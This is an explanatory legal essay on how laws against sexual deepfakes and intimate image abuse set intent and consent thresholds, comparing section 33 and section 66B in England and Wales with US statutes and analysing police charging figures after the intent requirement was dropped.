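# Harm and intent thresholds in the law against synthetic media abuse

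## The offences, the mental states and four test cases

Synthetic media are images, video or audio made or altered with software, usually AI, to show something that did not happen. A deepfake is synthetic media that realistically depicts an identifiable real person. Deepfakes are used in frauds, hoaxes and election campaigns, but lawmakers have concentrated on sexual deepfakes, which they treat as a form of intimate image abuse. Intimate image abuse means making, sharing or threatening to share real or fake sexual or nude images of a person without that person's consent.

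The resulting laws differ on what a prosecutor must prove. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, compared more than a dozen jurisdictions for the Northern Ireland Assembly and found that some have created offences based on lack of consent, with no need to prove motive, while others still require intent to cause harm or recklessness about it. These differences are easier to understand if you know how lawyers break an offence into its parts.

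### The parts of an offence

Criminal lawyers separate the external elements of an offence from the accused's mental state. The English textbook *Smith, Hogan, and Ormerod's Essentials of Criminal Law* (Child and Ormerod, 2019) divides the external elements into conduct, circumstances and result. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute wrote for US state legislatures, divides them the same way.

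A hypothetical offence might consist of sharing a fake nude of a person without that person's consent and so causing serious distress. The conduct is the sharing, the circumstances are that the picture is a fake nude of an identifiable person who did not consent, and the result is the distress. Without the distress requirement, this would be a conduct crime, complete as soon as someone shares the picture. Because distress is required, it is a result crime, and the prosecutor must also prove causation. This means proving that the distress would not have come about in the same way without the sharing, and that nothing broke the chain of causation between them. Causation could become the hardest part of the case if the victim was already distraught because someone else had posted real photographs of her that week.

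The mental element is what the accused must have intended, known, risked or believed. It attaches to each part of the offence separately, which causes a good deal of confusion. Someone who deliberately posts a fake has intended the posting, but he may not have intended the distress or known that the woman in the picture objected. It can therefore be quite easy to prove that he "intentionally shares" the fake but quite hard to prove that he "shares with intent to cause distress". Drafters do not always make clear which part a word like "intentionally" governs. Under the *Model Penal Code*, if a statute names a mental state without distinguishing among the parts, it applies to all of them unless a contrary purpose plainly appears. If the statute names none, recklessness is enough.

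An offence can also require a purpose without requiring that it be achieved. Child and Ormerod call this ulterior mens rea (mens rea is the traditional name for the mental element). For example, a person who enters a house meaning to steal commits burglary even if there is nothing worth taking. Likewise, if the offence is sharing a fake in order to humiliate someone, the prosecutor must prove that purpose but need not prove that anyone felt humiliated.

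A motive requirement is a rule that the accused must have acted for a stated purpose, such as causing distress. A harm element is a rule that the act must have caused harm, or been likely or intended to cause it. A rule requiring intent to cause distress is both. A consent-based offence has neither, because it depends on lack of consent, and the prosecutor need not prove a motive or any resulting harm.

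### Five levels of the mental element

Justice Elena Kagan set out the standard ranking of mental states in the US Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threatening Facebook messages. Purpose ranks highest and is the hardest to prove. A person acts with purpose when they want a particular result. For example, a man acts with the purpose of humiliating his former partner if he posts a fake nude of her on her employer's page because he wants her colleagues to shame her.

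Knowledge, one step down, means awareness that a result is practically certain, whether or not the person wants it. The man acts knowingly if he posts the same picture to win a bet, with no interest in his former partner's feelings, but is sure that she will see it and suffer. The *Model Penal Code* extends knowledge of a fact to awareness of a high probability that the fact exists, unless the person actually believes that it does not. This covers someone who thinks a clip is almost certainly fake and deliberately avoids finding out.

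The meaning of "intent" varies between these two levels. In the *Model Penal Code*, "intentionally" means purposely. English law defines intention more widely. Child and Ormerod (2021) include a person's aim, any necessary means to that aim, and a result the person foresaw as virtually certain, if the jury chooses to find intention from that foresight. The same phrase in an American and an English statute may therefore not cover the same people.

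Recklessness is knowingly taking an unjustified risk of a result. The man is reckless if he sends the picture to one friend, aware that this friend forwards everything, and hopes it goes no further. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the risk must be substantial, and ignoring it must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. The English test, as Child and Ormerod summarise it, requires only that the person foresees a risk and unreasonably takes it. Kagan observed that the gap between knowledge and recklessness is wider than the one between purpose and knowledge, because a reckless person need not expect the harm.

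An unreasonable belief is one that the accused sincerely held without good grounds. The man thinks that his former partner would be fine with a fake nude because she once laughed at a face-swap of the two of them. The *Model Penal Code* defines a reasonable belief as one that a person is neither reckless nor negligent in holding. A person is negligent when they fail to notice a risk that they should have noticed. If a statute excuses only a reasonable belief in consent, the man's sincere belief is not a defence. The test is what a sensible person in his position would have thought, so the prosecutor does not have to show that he knew she would object.

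Strict liability is liability without proof of any mental element. If a law banned passing on unlabelled fakes, with no exception for people who were fooled, a woman who forwarded a fake clip believing it was genuine news would commit the offence. Child and Ormerod apply the term to single parts of an offence as well as whole offences, so it also covers a law that requires an intention to forward the clip but not knowledge that it was fake. Legislatures in the *Model Penal Code* tradition are wary of strict liability. The Code keeps absolute liability for minor violations and for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly wanted it. Removing a motive requirement is a much smaller step than imposing strict liability, since the prosecutor may still have to prove that the accused knew, or had no reasonable ground to doubt, that the person depicted had not consented.

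These distinctions matter in practice because prosecutors cannot observe a state of mind and must infer it from captions, messages, the choice of audience and what the accused told the police. Kagan conceded that a mental element will shield some people from punishment "because the State cannot prove what the defendant thought", and that each more demanding mental state is harder to prove. The Court accepted some of these drawbacks so that people whose speech is lawful would be less afraid of breaking the law by accident.

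### Charges, claims and penalties

A criminal charge is only one legal response to a fake. The state brings the charge, must prove every part of the offence, and can ask for a prison sentence. In England and Wales, a court may convict only if it is sure of guilt, a rule that the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the main public prosecutor there, restates in *The Code for Crown Prosecutors*. American courts require proof "beyond a reasonable doubt".

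In a civil claim, the person depicted sues whoever made or shared the fake and normally has to show only that their account is more likely true than not. The mental element is not always less demanding than in a criminal case. An American public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, as the Supreme Court recalled in *Counterman*. The claimant also has to find the defendant and usually needs a lawyer. A successful claim brings money or a court order, and Bailie reports that a number of countries now offer both compensation and orders to remove sexual deepfakes from internet platforms.

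Regulators mostly deal with companies. To fine a platform, a regulator will usually have to show, on something like the civil standard of proof, that the company breached a statutory duty, such as taking down reported material in time. The regulator rarely has to prove that anyone at the company meant harm, though such intent may affect the size of the fine.

### From a report to a conviction

England and Wales publish figures for each stage of a criminal case, and they are easy to misread because the stages measure different things.

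Under the UK government's *Crime Recording Rules for Front line Officers and Staff* (2025), officers start by believing the victim. They record a crime if the account probably amounts to one and no credible evidence contradicts it, normally within 24 hours. They do so even if the victim wants no investigation, or the offender is under ten or lacks the mental capacity to form a criminal intent. Recorded offences therefore include many cases in which nobody has yet tested the mental element.

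Police figures also leave out many offences. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) cautions that they cover only notifiable offences that someone reported and the police recorded. Most summary offences, the less serious ones that magistrates try without a jury, are not notifiable. Officers also need not record certain incidents in schools, which leaves an obvious gap where the suspects are pupils. Forces make recording mistakes too. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official figures, reports that Sussex Police's recording accuracy fell from 94.6% in 2016 to 85.6% in the 2021–22 inspections, with a similar fall in Devon and Cornwall.

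Police then assign each recorded offence one of 22 outcomes, which the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales* (2025) lists in its technical annex. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) covers all sexual offences, the great majority of which do not involve fakes. Of those that police recorded in the year to March 2026, 4.7% had led to a charge or summons when the figures came out. Police had closed 47.6% for evidential difficulties and 14.5% because they identified no suspect, and 26.3% were still open. In about two-thirds of the cases closed for evidential difficulties, the victim did not support further action. A lower mental threshold does not help police find a suspect, and it may not lead more victims to support further action.

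In serious or complex cases, the CPS decides whether to charge. For each charge, prosecutors first ask whether a conviction is more likely than not, taking into account what the defence may argue. A case that fails this test must stop, however serious it is, so weak evidence of motive can end a prosecution before it reaches court. Prosecutors then ask whether the public interest requires a prosecution. They must give significant weight to a suspect's age if the suspect is under 18, and the younger the suspect, the less likely a charge. The CPS says that a decision not to charge does not necessarily mean there was no victim.

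The charge rate is the share of offences recorded by police that end in a charge or summons. It rises as cases age. For sexual offences recorded in the year to March 2025, the Home Office first published a rate of 4.2%, and a year later the rate for the same offences was 7.4%. Sexual offences that led to a charge typically took 284 days to reach one. A new offence's first-year charge rate will therefore understate its eventual rate, and a fair comparison between years uses the first published figure for each.

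A second method divides all the outcomes police assigned in a year, including those for older cases, by the offences they recorded that year. For a rare crime, this can give a rate above 100%. In the year to March 2026, 12.6% of charges in crimes with a victim were for a different offence from the one police recorded, and the Home Office cannot tell from its central data which one.

A charge still counts even if the court later acquits. After the charging stage, the Crown Prosecution Service's *Casework statistics* count defendants' cases, some of which end before trial, rather than offences. One student who posts fakes of five classmates might therefore appear as five recorded offences and one defendant. In its *CPS data summary Quarter 4 2025-2026*, the CPS describes its numbers as management information and leaves official statistics on convictions to the Ministry of Justice. Campaigners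 and journalists sometimes divide convictions by recorded offences, which mixes people with incidents and often combines figures from different years.

### Four test cases

Statutes are easier to compare when applied to the same facts. These four cases are invented, and each tests a different part of an offence.

- Case A: A student makes a fake nude of a classmate and posts it in a group chat as a joke, expecting that she will never see it.
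- Case B: A man makes a sexual fake of a colleague and shows it to nobody.
- Case C: A comedian publishes an unlabelled parody advertisement in a candidate's cloned voice.
- Case D: A researcher prompts an image model for fake nudes of real people to measure its safeguards.

In case A, the student shares the picture deliberately and without the classmate's consent. The difficulty is the student's mental state. The student wants a laugh and does not expect the classmate to suffer, but anyone in the group chat can save the picture and send it on, and a prosecutor would want to know whether the student thought about that.

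Case B involves no sharing. The colleague feels no distress unless she finds out, and the evidence may never leave the man's phone or computer. Any offence that covers him has to be based on his making the picture and on what he believed about her consent.

Nothing in case C is sexual. The comedian knows that the voice is a clone and intends the public to hear it, but wants them to get the joke. Without a label, some listeners may miss the joke, and the candidate might object just as strongly even if everyone got it.

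The researcher in case D asks for fake nudes of real people, which the law is trying to prevent, knowing that the people named in the prompts have not agreed. The researcher does this to make such pictures harder to produce. If the safeguards work, the researcher has only asked for the pictures and none exist, but if they fail, the researcher has fake nudes of real people.

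## Intent to cause distress

The student in case A only wanted a laugh, and whether that matters depends on the statute. From April 2015 to January 2024, to convict someone of the main offence of sharing intimate images in England and Wales, prosecutors had to prove that the accused meant to distress the person in the picture. Parliament then replaced that offence with one based on lack of consent, and required proof of intent to distress only for more serious versions.

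### Section 33

The older offence was section 33 of the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015*. Ministers proposed it to deal with what the Ministry of Justice's *Factsheet* (2014) called revenge pornography, a name that implies offenders want revenge. In the *Criminal Justice and Courts Bill Debate* (2014), published in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, one peer told the House of Lords that the "inflicting of pain and humiliation is the only motive". If that were true, a motive requirement would exclude no offenders.

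Liberal Democrat peers proposed a different offence that October, and Lib Dem Voice's *Lib Dem Peers try to make revenge porn a criminal offence* printed the text. Their version had no motive requirement. It covered anyone who published a private sexual image of an identifiable person without consent and so caused that person distress, unless the publisher reasonably believed that the person had consented. Parliament passed the government's version, under which prosecutors had to prove that:

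- the accused disclosed a photograph or film to someone other than the person in it;
- the image was private and sexual;
- the person in it did not consent to the disclosure; and
- the accused intended to cause that person distress.

The maximum sentence was two years in prison. From June 2021 the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015* also covered threats to disclose.

Subsection (8) made the last element harder to prove. A court could not find that the accused intended distress "merely because that was a natural and probable consequence" of the disclosure. Almost anyone would expect a woman to be upset if a nude photograph of her reached her colleagues. A jury could consider that, but it also needed other evidence, such as a message in which the accused looked forward to her reaction.

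Sharing a deepfake was not an offence under section 33, even if the aim was to humiliate the person shown. The section applied to a "photograph or film", which had to include an image captured by a camera, so it excluded pictures generated entirely by software. An altered photograph counted unless it was private or sexual only because of the alteration. The section also excluded a real nude photograph with someone else's face pasted onto it.

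### Section 66B

On 31 January 2024, Parliament replaced section 33 of the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015* with section 66B of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, inserted through the *Online Safety Act 2023*. A person commits the base offence by intentionally sharing a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" another person in an intimate state, if that person does not consent and the sharer does not reasonably believe that they do. The base offence covers fakes, through the words "appears to show", and does not require intent to cause distress. Because both changes took effect together, a rise in deepfake cases after that date would not by itself show that the intent requirement had been holding them back.

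Section 66B also contains three more serious offences, two for sharing with a stated purpose and one for threats.

| Offence | Purpose or other mental state to prove, beyond intentional sharing | Does a reasonable belief in consent prevent conviction? | Maximum prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 33 (2015 to 2024) | Intent to distress the person depicted | No separate rule | Two years |
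| 66B(1), base offence | None | Yes | Six months |
| 66B(2) | Intent to cause alarm, distress or humiliation | No separate rule | Two years |
| 66B(3) | Sexual gratification, for the sharer or someone else | Yes | Two years |
| 66B(4), threat to share | Intent that the person, or someone who knows them, will fear the threat, or recklessness about it | No separate rule | Two years |

The six-month maximum sentence will rise to 51 weeks if ministers bring a provision of a 2003 Act into force. On a threat charge, the prosecutor need not prove that the image exists, so the offence covers someone who threatens to post a fake they have not made.

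Section 66B(2) has no rule about the accused's belief in consent, probably because someone who sets out to humiliate a person can hardly think that the person has agreed to it. The omission matters in practice when a court acquits on 66B(2), because it may convict of the base offence instead. Before doing so, the court must consider whether the accused reasonably believed in consent. The accused may also rely on a reasonable excuse, a defence that exists only for the base offence and that the accused must prove.

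Police still look for motives. In 2024/25 West Midlands Police recorded 87 base offences, 559 offences in a category that combines the distress and gratification offences, and 258 threats. These figures cover one force and count recorded offences, not charges, but they suggest that the base offence has so far served more as a fallback than as the standard charge.

Parliament has since extended the same grading to people who take intimate photographs. Schedule 13 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has a base offence of taking or recording without consent, and more serious offences where the aim is to cause distress or obtain gratification. It also gives prosecutors longer to charge the base sharing offence, which would otherwise fall under the short time limit for minor crimes. None of this took effect when the Act received Royal Assent.

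### Why the Law Commission dropped the motive

The new structure came from the Law Commission's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022). The Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms to the government, had two main objections to the old law.

Existing offences covered only two motives, causing distress and obtaining sexual gratification, and section 33 covered only distress. The Commission had heard of people sharing images as a joke, for money, to gain status, in exchange for other images or because they felt like it. None of them committed an offence under section 33 unless they also meant to cause distress.

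Intent was also difficult to prove. Someone could admit to sharing an image without consent and still escape prosecution because nobody could prove why they had done it. In *Reforms to laws around intimate image abuse proposed to better protect victims*, which announced its provisional proposals, the Commission said many victims had described cases ending for this reason. These accounts are not a count of failed cases, so they cannot show how often motive was the real obstacle.

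The Commission kept the more serious offences because it thought that people who act with certain purposes deserve more blame. In its view, the harm to a victim does not depend directly on the offender's motive. It compared the grading of the offences to the distinction between murder and manslaughter.

A requirement to prove malice or gratification excludes many innocent people from the offence without the law having to list them, such as grandparents who post a picture of a newborn in the bath, or a doctor who photographs an unconscious patient's injury. After dropping this requirement, the Commission had to write exceptions for family photographs and children's medical care, and a reasonable excuse defence for purposes such as detecting crime, genuine scientific work and the public interest.

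### The same dispute in the United States

For years, American states had debated whether to require such intent, mostly in relation to real photographs. Foley (2021), in *But, I Didn't Mean to Hurt You*, sorted their laws into harassment-based statutes, which require intent to harm or harass the person depicted, and privacy-based statutes, which treat the sharing itself as the wrong and require no such intent. By 2020, 48 states, Washington DC and Guam had some law on the subject, and 36 of those 50 laws required intent to harm in some form.

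Arizona's statute lists intent to "harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce", which is wider than section 33 because it covers a man who posts pictures to force a former partner to return to him. Florida requires prosecutors to prove intent to cause substantial emotional distress, while Illinois and Connecticut require no intent to harm. Some of the 14 laws without an intent-to-harm requirement, such as Idaho's, are not privacy-based because they deal only with secret filming.

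Foley's examples show who escapes liability under a law that requires intent to harass. A 25-year-old man sent nude photographs of his girlfriend to his father to brag about her body and their sex life. Members of Marines United, a Facebook group of about 30,000, shared thousands of explicit pictures of servicewomen, although the group's code of conduct banned "threats, harm or harassment". Most of them probably wanted entertainment. Whether the US Constitution requires proof of intent is a separate question from whether requiring it is a good idea.

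### The case for a motive requirement

Defenders of the intent requirement can argue that punishment should follow blame, and that a man who posts a nude to make a woman suffer is more to blame than a man who posts it to impress his friends. Both premises are plausible, and the Law Commission accepted them, but they do not show that the second man should go unpunished. For that, defenders must also hold that sharing a nude of someone without permission, to impress friends, is not bad enough to be a crime. The two sides disagree about this last claim, which the Commission rejected. A graded law still takes malice into account by raising the maximum sentence from six months to two years.

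Some people who accept a consent-based offence want the law to specify more motives. *The impact of proposed intimate image abuse offences on domestic violence* supports a separate offence of sharing with intent to control or coerce, so that a conviction shows what an abusive partner was doing. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, thought the offence of sharing with intent to humiliate could cover this well enough.

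Another argument for requiring intent to cause distress is that people should be able to tell when they are about to commit a crime. Someone who sets out to hurt another person already knows that they are doing wrong, but someone who forwards a picture from a group chat may not. Few criminal rules are as simple as "ask before you share a nude of someone", but the details are more complicated. The Bar Council drafted nine questions that a jury might have to answer on the Commission's provisional base offence, and five of them concerned whether the picture was taken in a public place or had already been public. A wider offence needs more such questions. A motive requirement makes some exceptions unnecessary, although it gives the jury the harder task of deciding what the accused wanted.

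The criminal law should arguably leave alone people who share images without thinking, and a consent-based offence already excludes many of them. The accused must have shared the image intentionally, which excludes someone who presses the wrong button and, in the Commission's example, a photographer who does not notice a nude person in the background. The prosecutor must also prove that the accused had no reasonable belief in consent, so the base offence is not one of strict liability.

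Part of the worry remains, because under section 66B a man who sincerely but unreasonably believes that a woman has consented can go to prison for up to six months. Anyone who thinks that negligence should never lead to prison has a real objection to this, but requiring knowledge of, or recklessness about, the lack of consent would meet it without a motive requirement.

### The case against it

Opponents of the requirement tend to argue first that the law exists to protect people's privacy and sexual autonomy, and that a victim loses both whatever the offender was thinking. The Illinois Supreme Court took this view in *People v. Austin* (2019), holding that the motive "has no bearing on the resulting harm". The First Amendment Scholars' 2023 brief to the US Supreme Court in *Counterman*, written by law professors including Danielle Citron and Mary Anne Franks, quoted that ruling. The brief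 opposed motive requirements for threats and stalking, then applied the same argument to intimate images.

Criminal law often treats equal harms differently. A death, for example, may be murder, manslaughter or an accident. Equal harm therefore does not by itself justify dropping the requirement of intent to cause distress. The argument also needs the premise that sharing the image without good reason to think the subject agrees is blameworthy enough for a conviction, even without that intent. Most people would probably accept this for a nude photograph, since everyone knows that such pictures are private. It is just as plausible for a realistic fake, whose maker knows that the subject never posed for it.

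The scholars also argue that a motive requirement misses most offenders. They cite a 2017 online survey in which 79% of those who had shared such images reported some motive other than hurting the victim. That figure may be too high, because people describing their own misconduct have reason to deny malice, and the survey predates today's image generators. But even if a large minority of them were lying, the peer who thought that pain and humiliation were the only motive was wrong.

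A defender of the intent requirement could add more motives to the list. The Law Commission, for instance, asked whether to add an offence of sharing for gain. A longer list would catch some more offenders, but a joke or a whim is hard to define as a purpose, and prosecutors would still have to prove the motive named in the charge.

Finally, the scholars warned that a motive requirement would give stalkers a "roadmap for avoiding prosecution", since anyone who knew the rule would know what to deny. Their example is Anthony Elonis, who won a Supreme Court case about threats in 2015 and then used social media to explain how he could get away with stalking and "revenge porn". His later history weakens the example, because a jury convicted him of cyberstalking in 2022 despite his free-speech defence, which suggests that juries can reject denials when the messages are bad enough.

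Defenders of the requirement can also argue that an accused person can deny any mental element. A man accused of the base offence can say he thought the woman had agreed. But under section 66B, the court decides whether that belief was reasonable by looking at all the circumstances, including any steps he took to find out. If he never asked, and no message from her suggests that she agreed, his word will not help him much. A claim that he meant no harm needs no such support, and under section 33 the prosecutor had to disprove it.

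### Case A under both statutes

Under section 33 the student in case A would have committed no offence, whatever the motive, because only the alteration made the classmate's picture sexual.

Suppose instead that the picture was a real nude that the classmate had once sent to the student. The student disclosed it without her consent to amuse the group, expecting that she would never see it. The student did not aim to distress her, use her distress as a means to that amusement, or foresee it as virtually certain. A student who realised that others might pass the picture on was reckless, but recklessness was not enough to convict. Without further evidence, such as a message saying "wait till she sees this", a court should have acquitted.

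Section 66B covers fake images, so a student who posts one of a classmate as a joke commits the base offence if she has not consented and the student has no reason to think that she would. The Bar Council agreed with the Commission that a joke should be no defence where the sharer has no reason to believe in consent. A prosecutor could seek a conviction under section 66B(2) by arguing that the purpose of the joke was to humiliate her in front of classmates. If the court was not sure of that, it could still convict the student of the base offence. If the classmate is under 18, the separate law on indecent images of children may also apply.

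The student might offer three excuses, which people often confuse. "I posted it by accident" is a denial of intent to share, and if the court thinks it may be true, there is no offence under either statute. "I didn't mean to upset her" is a denial of intent to distress, which would have defeated a section 33 charge over the real photograph but makes no difference to the base offence. "I thought she'd be fine with it" is a claim of belief in consent, and the court will want to know the reasons for that belief. A message in which she apparently approved the picture might be enough, even if a friend had forged it, but her usual taste for crude jokes would not be.

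## Charging figures after intent requirements were dropped

Police figures show no rise in charges in England and Wales after Parliament dropped the intent requirement in section 33 in January 2024. Charges should have risen if the requirement had been blocking many good cases. But the figures have several faults, and a six-month deadline on the new base offence makes them a weaker test of the lower threshold than they seem.

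### Refuge's count

The widest count comes from Refuge, a domestic abuse charity that had campaigned to make threats to share intimate images a crime. In 2026 it sent freedom-of-information requests to all 43 police forces in England and Wales, and Jones reports the results in *Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates*. Refuge used replies from 27 forces, 25 of which gave enough detail on how their cases ended. The count does not include London's Metropolitan Police, Kent, Merseyside or Thames Valley.

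From July 2021 to February 2026 the 25 forces recorded 21,905 offences of sharing or threatening to share intimate images, of which 1,047 (4.8%) led to a charge or summons. Refuge's years run from July to June, so the law changed in the middle of the third. The cleanest comparison is between the first year, which fell wholly under section 33, and the fourth, wholly under section 66B.

| | Year to June 2022 | Year to June 2025 |
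|---|---|---|
| Offences recorded | 4,058 | 5,151 |
| Charges or summonses | 236 | 233 |
| Charge rate | 5.8% | 4.5% |

Recorded offences rose by 26.9% and charges stayed where they were. At the earlier rate, 5,151 offences would have produced about 300 charges.

In 12,265 cases, 56% of the total, police knew who the suspect was but charged nobody. The victim withdrew or did not support further action in 6,848 of these. In the other 5,417, the victim was willing to continue, but officers or prosecutors did not think they had enough evidence. The remaining 8,593 offences were still open or had ended in some other way, for example because police found no suspect.

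Police identified a suspect but nobody was charged in 56% of all recorded offences. *Closing the intimate image abuse gap* (Police Professional, 2026) reported the 56% as a share of the cases with an identified suspect. That share is about 92%, counting only the charged cases and these 12,265 uncharged ones.

### How many cases could a lower threshold rescue?

Dropping a motive requirement helps only in cases that failed for lack of proof of motive. These should be among the 5,417 evidential failures, but the police outcome code does not separate them from cases that failed for other reasons. The code also covers cases in which police have circulated a suspect as wanted but cannot trace them.

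If one in five of the 5,417 failed on motive alone, and a consent-based offence would have turned each of them into a charge, the number of charges would rise by 1,083, from 1,047 to 2,130, or about 9.7% of all recorded offences. If police had instead prevented one in five of the 6,848 withdrawals and charged every one of those suspects, there would be 1,370 more charges and a rate of about 11%. Both results are only illustrations, because the one-in-five share is invented and nothing in Refuge's data supports it over one in ten or one in three.

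The figure for withdrawals is also too high, because police do not charge every suspect whose victim supports the case. Where they had both a known suspect and the victim's support, they charged about 16% of cases (1,047 of 6,464, assuming that the victim supported every case that was charged). At that rate, keeping the support of one in five victims who withdrew would add only about 220 charges and bring the overall rate to 5.8%. To get the same 1,083 extra charges, police would have to keep the support of nearly all the victims who withdrew. So if the motive requirement caused a fifth of the evidential failures, dropping it would increase charges substantially.

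Even if all 5,417 cases had failed because motive could not be proved, and the new law had led to a charge in each one, seven in ten recorded offences would still have ended without a charge.

### Evidential failures before and after

Two large forces published enough detail to check whether fewer cases failed for evidential reasons after the change. Greater Manchester Police (2026) answered Refuge's questions in full. West Midlands Police is not among Refuge's 25 forces, but it released its outcomes separately for each offence. The percentages below are shares of the offences each force recorded that year. "Evidential failures" again covers only cases with a known suspect and a victim willing to support the case.

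| Year to June | Law | Greater Manchester: recorded | Charged | Evidential failures | West Midlands: recorded | Charged | Evidential failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Old | 522 | 23 (4.4%) | 123 (24%) | – | – | – |
| 2023 | Old | 585 | 26 (4.4%) | 172 (29%) | 823 | 20 (2.4%) | 179 (22%) |
| 2024 | Both | 515 | 27 (5.2%) | 132 (26%) | 648 | 16 (2.5%) | 125 (19%) |
| 2025 | New | 649 | 21 (3.2%) | 156 (24%) | 904 | 20 (2.2%) | 192 (21%) |

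If the motive requirement had caused a fifth of evidential failures, removing it should have cut the share of cases that failed on evidence from about 25% to about 20%. Across the two forces, that share fell from 24.6% under the old law to 22.4% in the year to June 2025. A fall of that size could easily be chance, and some of it will probably disappear as police close the remaining cases. The charge rate also fell, so the drop in evidential failures did not lead to extra charges.

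Between the end of January 2024 and February 2026, West Midlands Police recorded 199 base offences under the new law, which require no proof of purpose, and 1,254 offences of sharing to cause distress or for sexual gratification. Of the base-offence cases, 23% failed on evidence, compared with 21% of the others. Victims withdrew in 38% of cases in each group. Cases that required proof of purpose were therefore no more likely to fail on evidence.

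This comparison is weakened by the fact that officers choose the label when they record an offence, and a prosecutor can later charge a different one. A case recorded as sharing to cause distress may have gone ahead only because the base offence was available as an alternative. Charges were few, but the rate was slightly higher for the base offence, which has the lower threshold. Police charged 8 of the 199 base offences (4%) and 26 of the 1,254 others (2%). Six of those eight charges came in the last eight months of the period, so prosecutors may be starting to use the base offence more.

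Forces applying the same law had very different charge rates, so something other than the statute clearly matters a great deal. Over the whole period, Jones found a charge rate of 10.4% in Cheshire, 8.4% in Norfolk, 2.8% in Durham and 0.9% in Dyfed-Powys, where police charged one offence out of 112. If all 25 forces had matched Cheshire's rate, they would have made about 2,270 charges, more than in the illustration where a lower threshold turned a fifth of the evidential failures into charges. Differences in recording may explain part of the gap, since a force that logs every minor report will have a lower charge rate than one that logs only the serious ones.

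Refuge's specialist staff say evidence runs short because victims often have no copy of the image and officers can be slow to get one from the suspect's phone. Some officers invite the suspect to a voluntary interview, which gives him time to delete the image. In some cases police took the victim's phone instead of the suspect's. These accounts come from one charity's caseload, and women whose cases went smoothly may never have needed its help. But none of the problems they describe involves motive, and Police Professional also took the evidential failures as a sign of weak investigative skills.

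Arrest figures are little help in judging this because they leave out suspects whom officers interview voluntarily, as West Midlands Police pointed out when it released its own figures. Northamptonshire Police reported 99 reports from adult victims in the first year of section 66B, and its count of 25 arrests may understate how many suspects its officers questioned.

### Faults in the comparison

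The most obvious problem with Refuge's charge-rate trend is the growth in recorded threats. Police did not have to record threats separately before 31 January 2024, and only 11 forces could identify them. In those forces, recorded threats rose by 344% between the years to June 2022 and June 2025, partly because recording improved. If police rarely bring charges for threats, recording more of them would lower the overall charge rate even if police handled sharing cases the same way.

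The figures do not support this. The eight forces that could give a figure charged 5.1% of threats recorded in the year to June 2025, slightly more than the 4.5% for all intimate image offences in the 25 forces. Greater Manchester Police searched its crime descriptions for the word "threat" and read the results by hand, which gives a rough count for every year. It recorded 127 more offences in the fourth year than in the first, and threats account for 95 of them. Without threats, the force's charge rate fell more steeply, from 5.2% in the first year (22 of 424 offences) to 2.6% in the fourth (12 of 456), although the numbers are small.

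Police Professional drew a harsher conclusion about threats, that there had been "Not one conviction" in five years. Jones reported only that Refuge's specialist team had not supported any survivor whose perpetrator was convicted of threatening to share an image. The team sees a fraction of all victims, so its experience is not a national count.

Reports have also risen, which makes the charge rate hard to interpret. The 25 forces recorded 4,065 offences in the eight months to February 2026, slightly more than in the whole of the first year. Some of the increase must come from the wider law, which covers jokes and fakes that were not offences before. The ONS found a similar effect nationally in *Sexual offences prevalence and trends, England and Wales* (2025). Police recorded 11% more sexual offences in the year to March 2025, and over half of the increase, about 13,000 offences, came from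 two new offences: sharing or threatening to share intimate images, and sending pictures of genitals. The ONS cautioned that this may not mean more crime. Part of the increase may be a change of category, since the old sharing offence was not in the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*.

A charge rate can fall even when a law is working. If the wider offence brings in a thousand extra reports and police charge 20 of those suspects, the rate drops but 20 more people face a court. This explanation does not fit the English figures, because the number of charges did not rise.

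A better defence is that police have had less time to bring charges in recent cases. They had almost four years to charge offences recorded in the year to June 2022, but as little as eight months for those recorded in June 2025. The charge rate for sexual offences as a whole can rise by three percentage points in the year after the Home Office first publishes it. The forces in Refuge's data needed 67 more charges, or 1.3% of the fourth year's offences, to return to a charge rate of 5.8%. The national fall in the charge rate may therefore disappear as police bring more charges in recent cases.

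In the West Midlands, only 10 of the 904 offences recorded in the year to June 2025 were still open when the force released its figures, so the charge rate of 2.2% must be close to final. It is no better than the 2.4% under the old law. Meanwhile, according to the Home Office, the charge rate for all crimes with a victim rose from 4.6% in the year to March 2022 to 7.3% in the year to March 2026. For sexual offences, it rose from 2.9% to 4.7%, based on first-published figures for both years. Whatever raised charge rates for other crimes apparently did little for intimate image abuse.

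### The six-month deadline

The time limit on minor offences is the most serious fault in the test, because it affects the cases that the lower threshold was meant to let prosecutors charge. The base offence can be tried only in a magistrates' court, and prosecutors normally have six months from the date of such an offence to begin a case. The offences of sharing to cause distress or for gratification can also be tried in the Crown Court and have no such limit.

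In a hypothetical case, a man posts a nude of his former girlfriend in January to amuse his friends. She finds out in April and goes to the police, who take his phone. The forensic report proving that he posted it comes back in August. Nothing suggests that he wanted to distress her or sought sexual gratification, so only the base offence under section 66B fits, and the deadline for charging it passed in July. He would also have escaped under section 33, because nobody could prove his motive.

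Dorset Police (2024) recorded 32 reports under section 66B between February and June 2024. The force said it had charged no one with sharing deepfakes, and explained that forensic examination of devices often takes a long time. Such delays are ordinary for sexual offences as a whole, where a charge typically takes more than nine months.

Alex Davies-Jones, a justice minister, told Parliament in March 2025 that the government would extend the time limit for the newer offence of creating a deepfake, so that prosecutors could act on fakes that came to light late. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will do the same for the base sharing offence once that part of the Act is in force. Refuge's figures therefore all describe a consent-based offence with a short time limit. A fairer test of the threshold would use at least two years of cases from the day that extension takes effect.

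### What happened in court

Section 33 prosecutions did not often collapse at court, which suggests that juries and magistrates seldom refused to find an intent to cause distress. The Law Commission's impact assessment, published with its 2022 recommendations, lists the outcomes of section 33 cases in magistrates' courts from 2017 to 2021. Of the 1,095 defendants prosecuted, magistrates convicted 808 and sent 177 to the Crown Court for trial. The cases against the other 110, one in ten, ended in the magistrates' court without a conviction, and magistrates dismissed the charge in only 24 of those.

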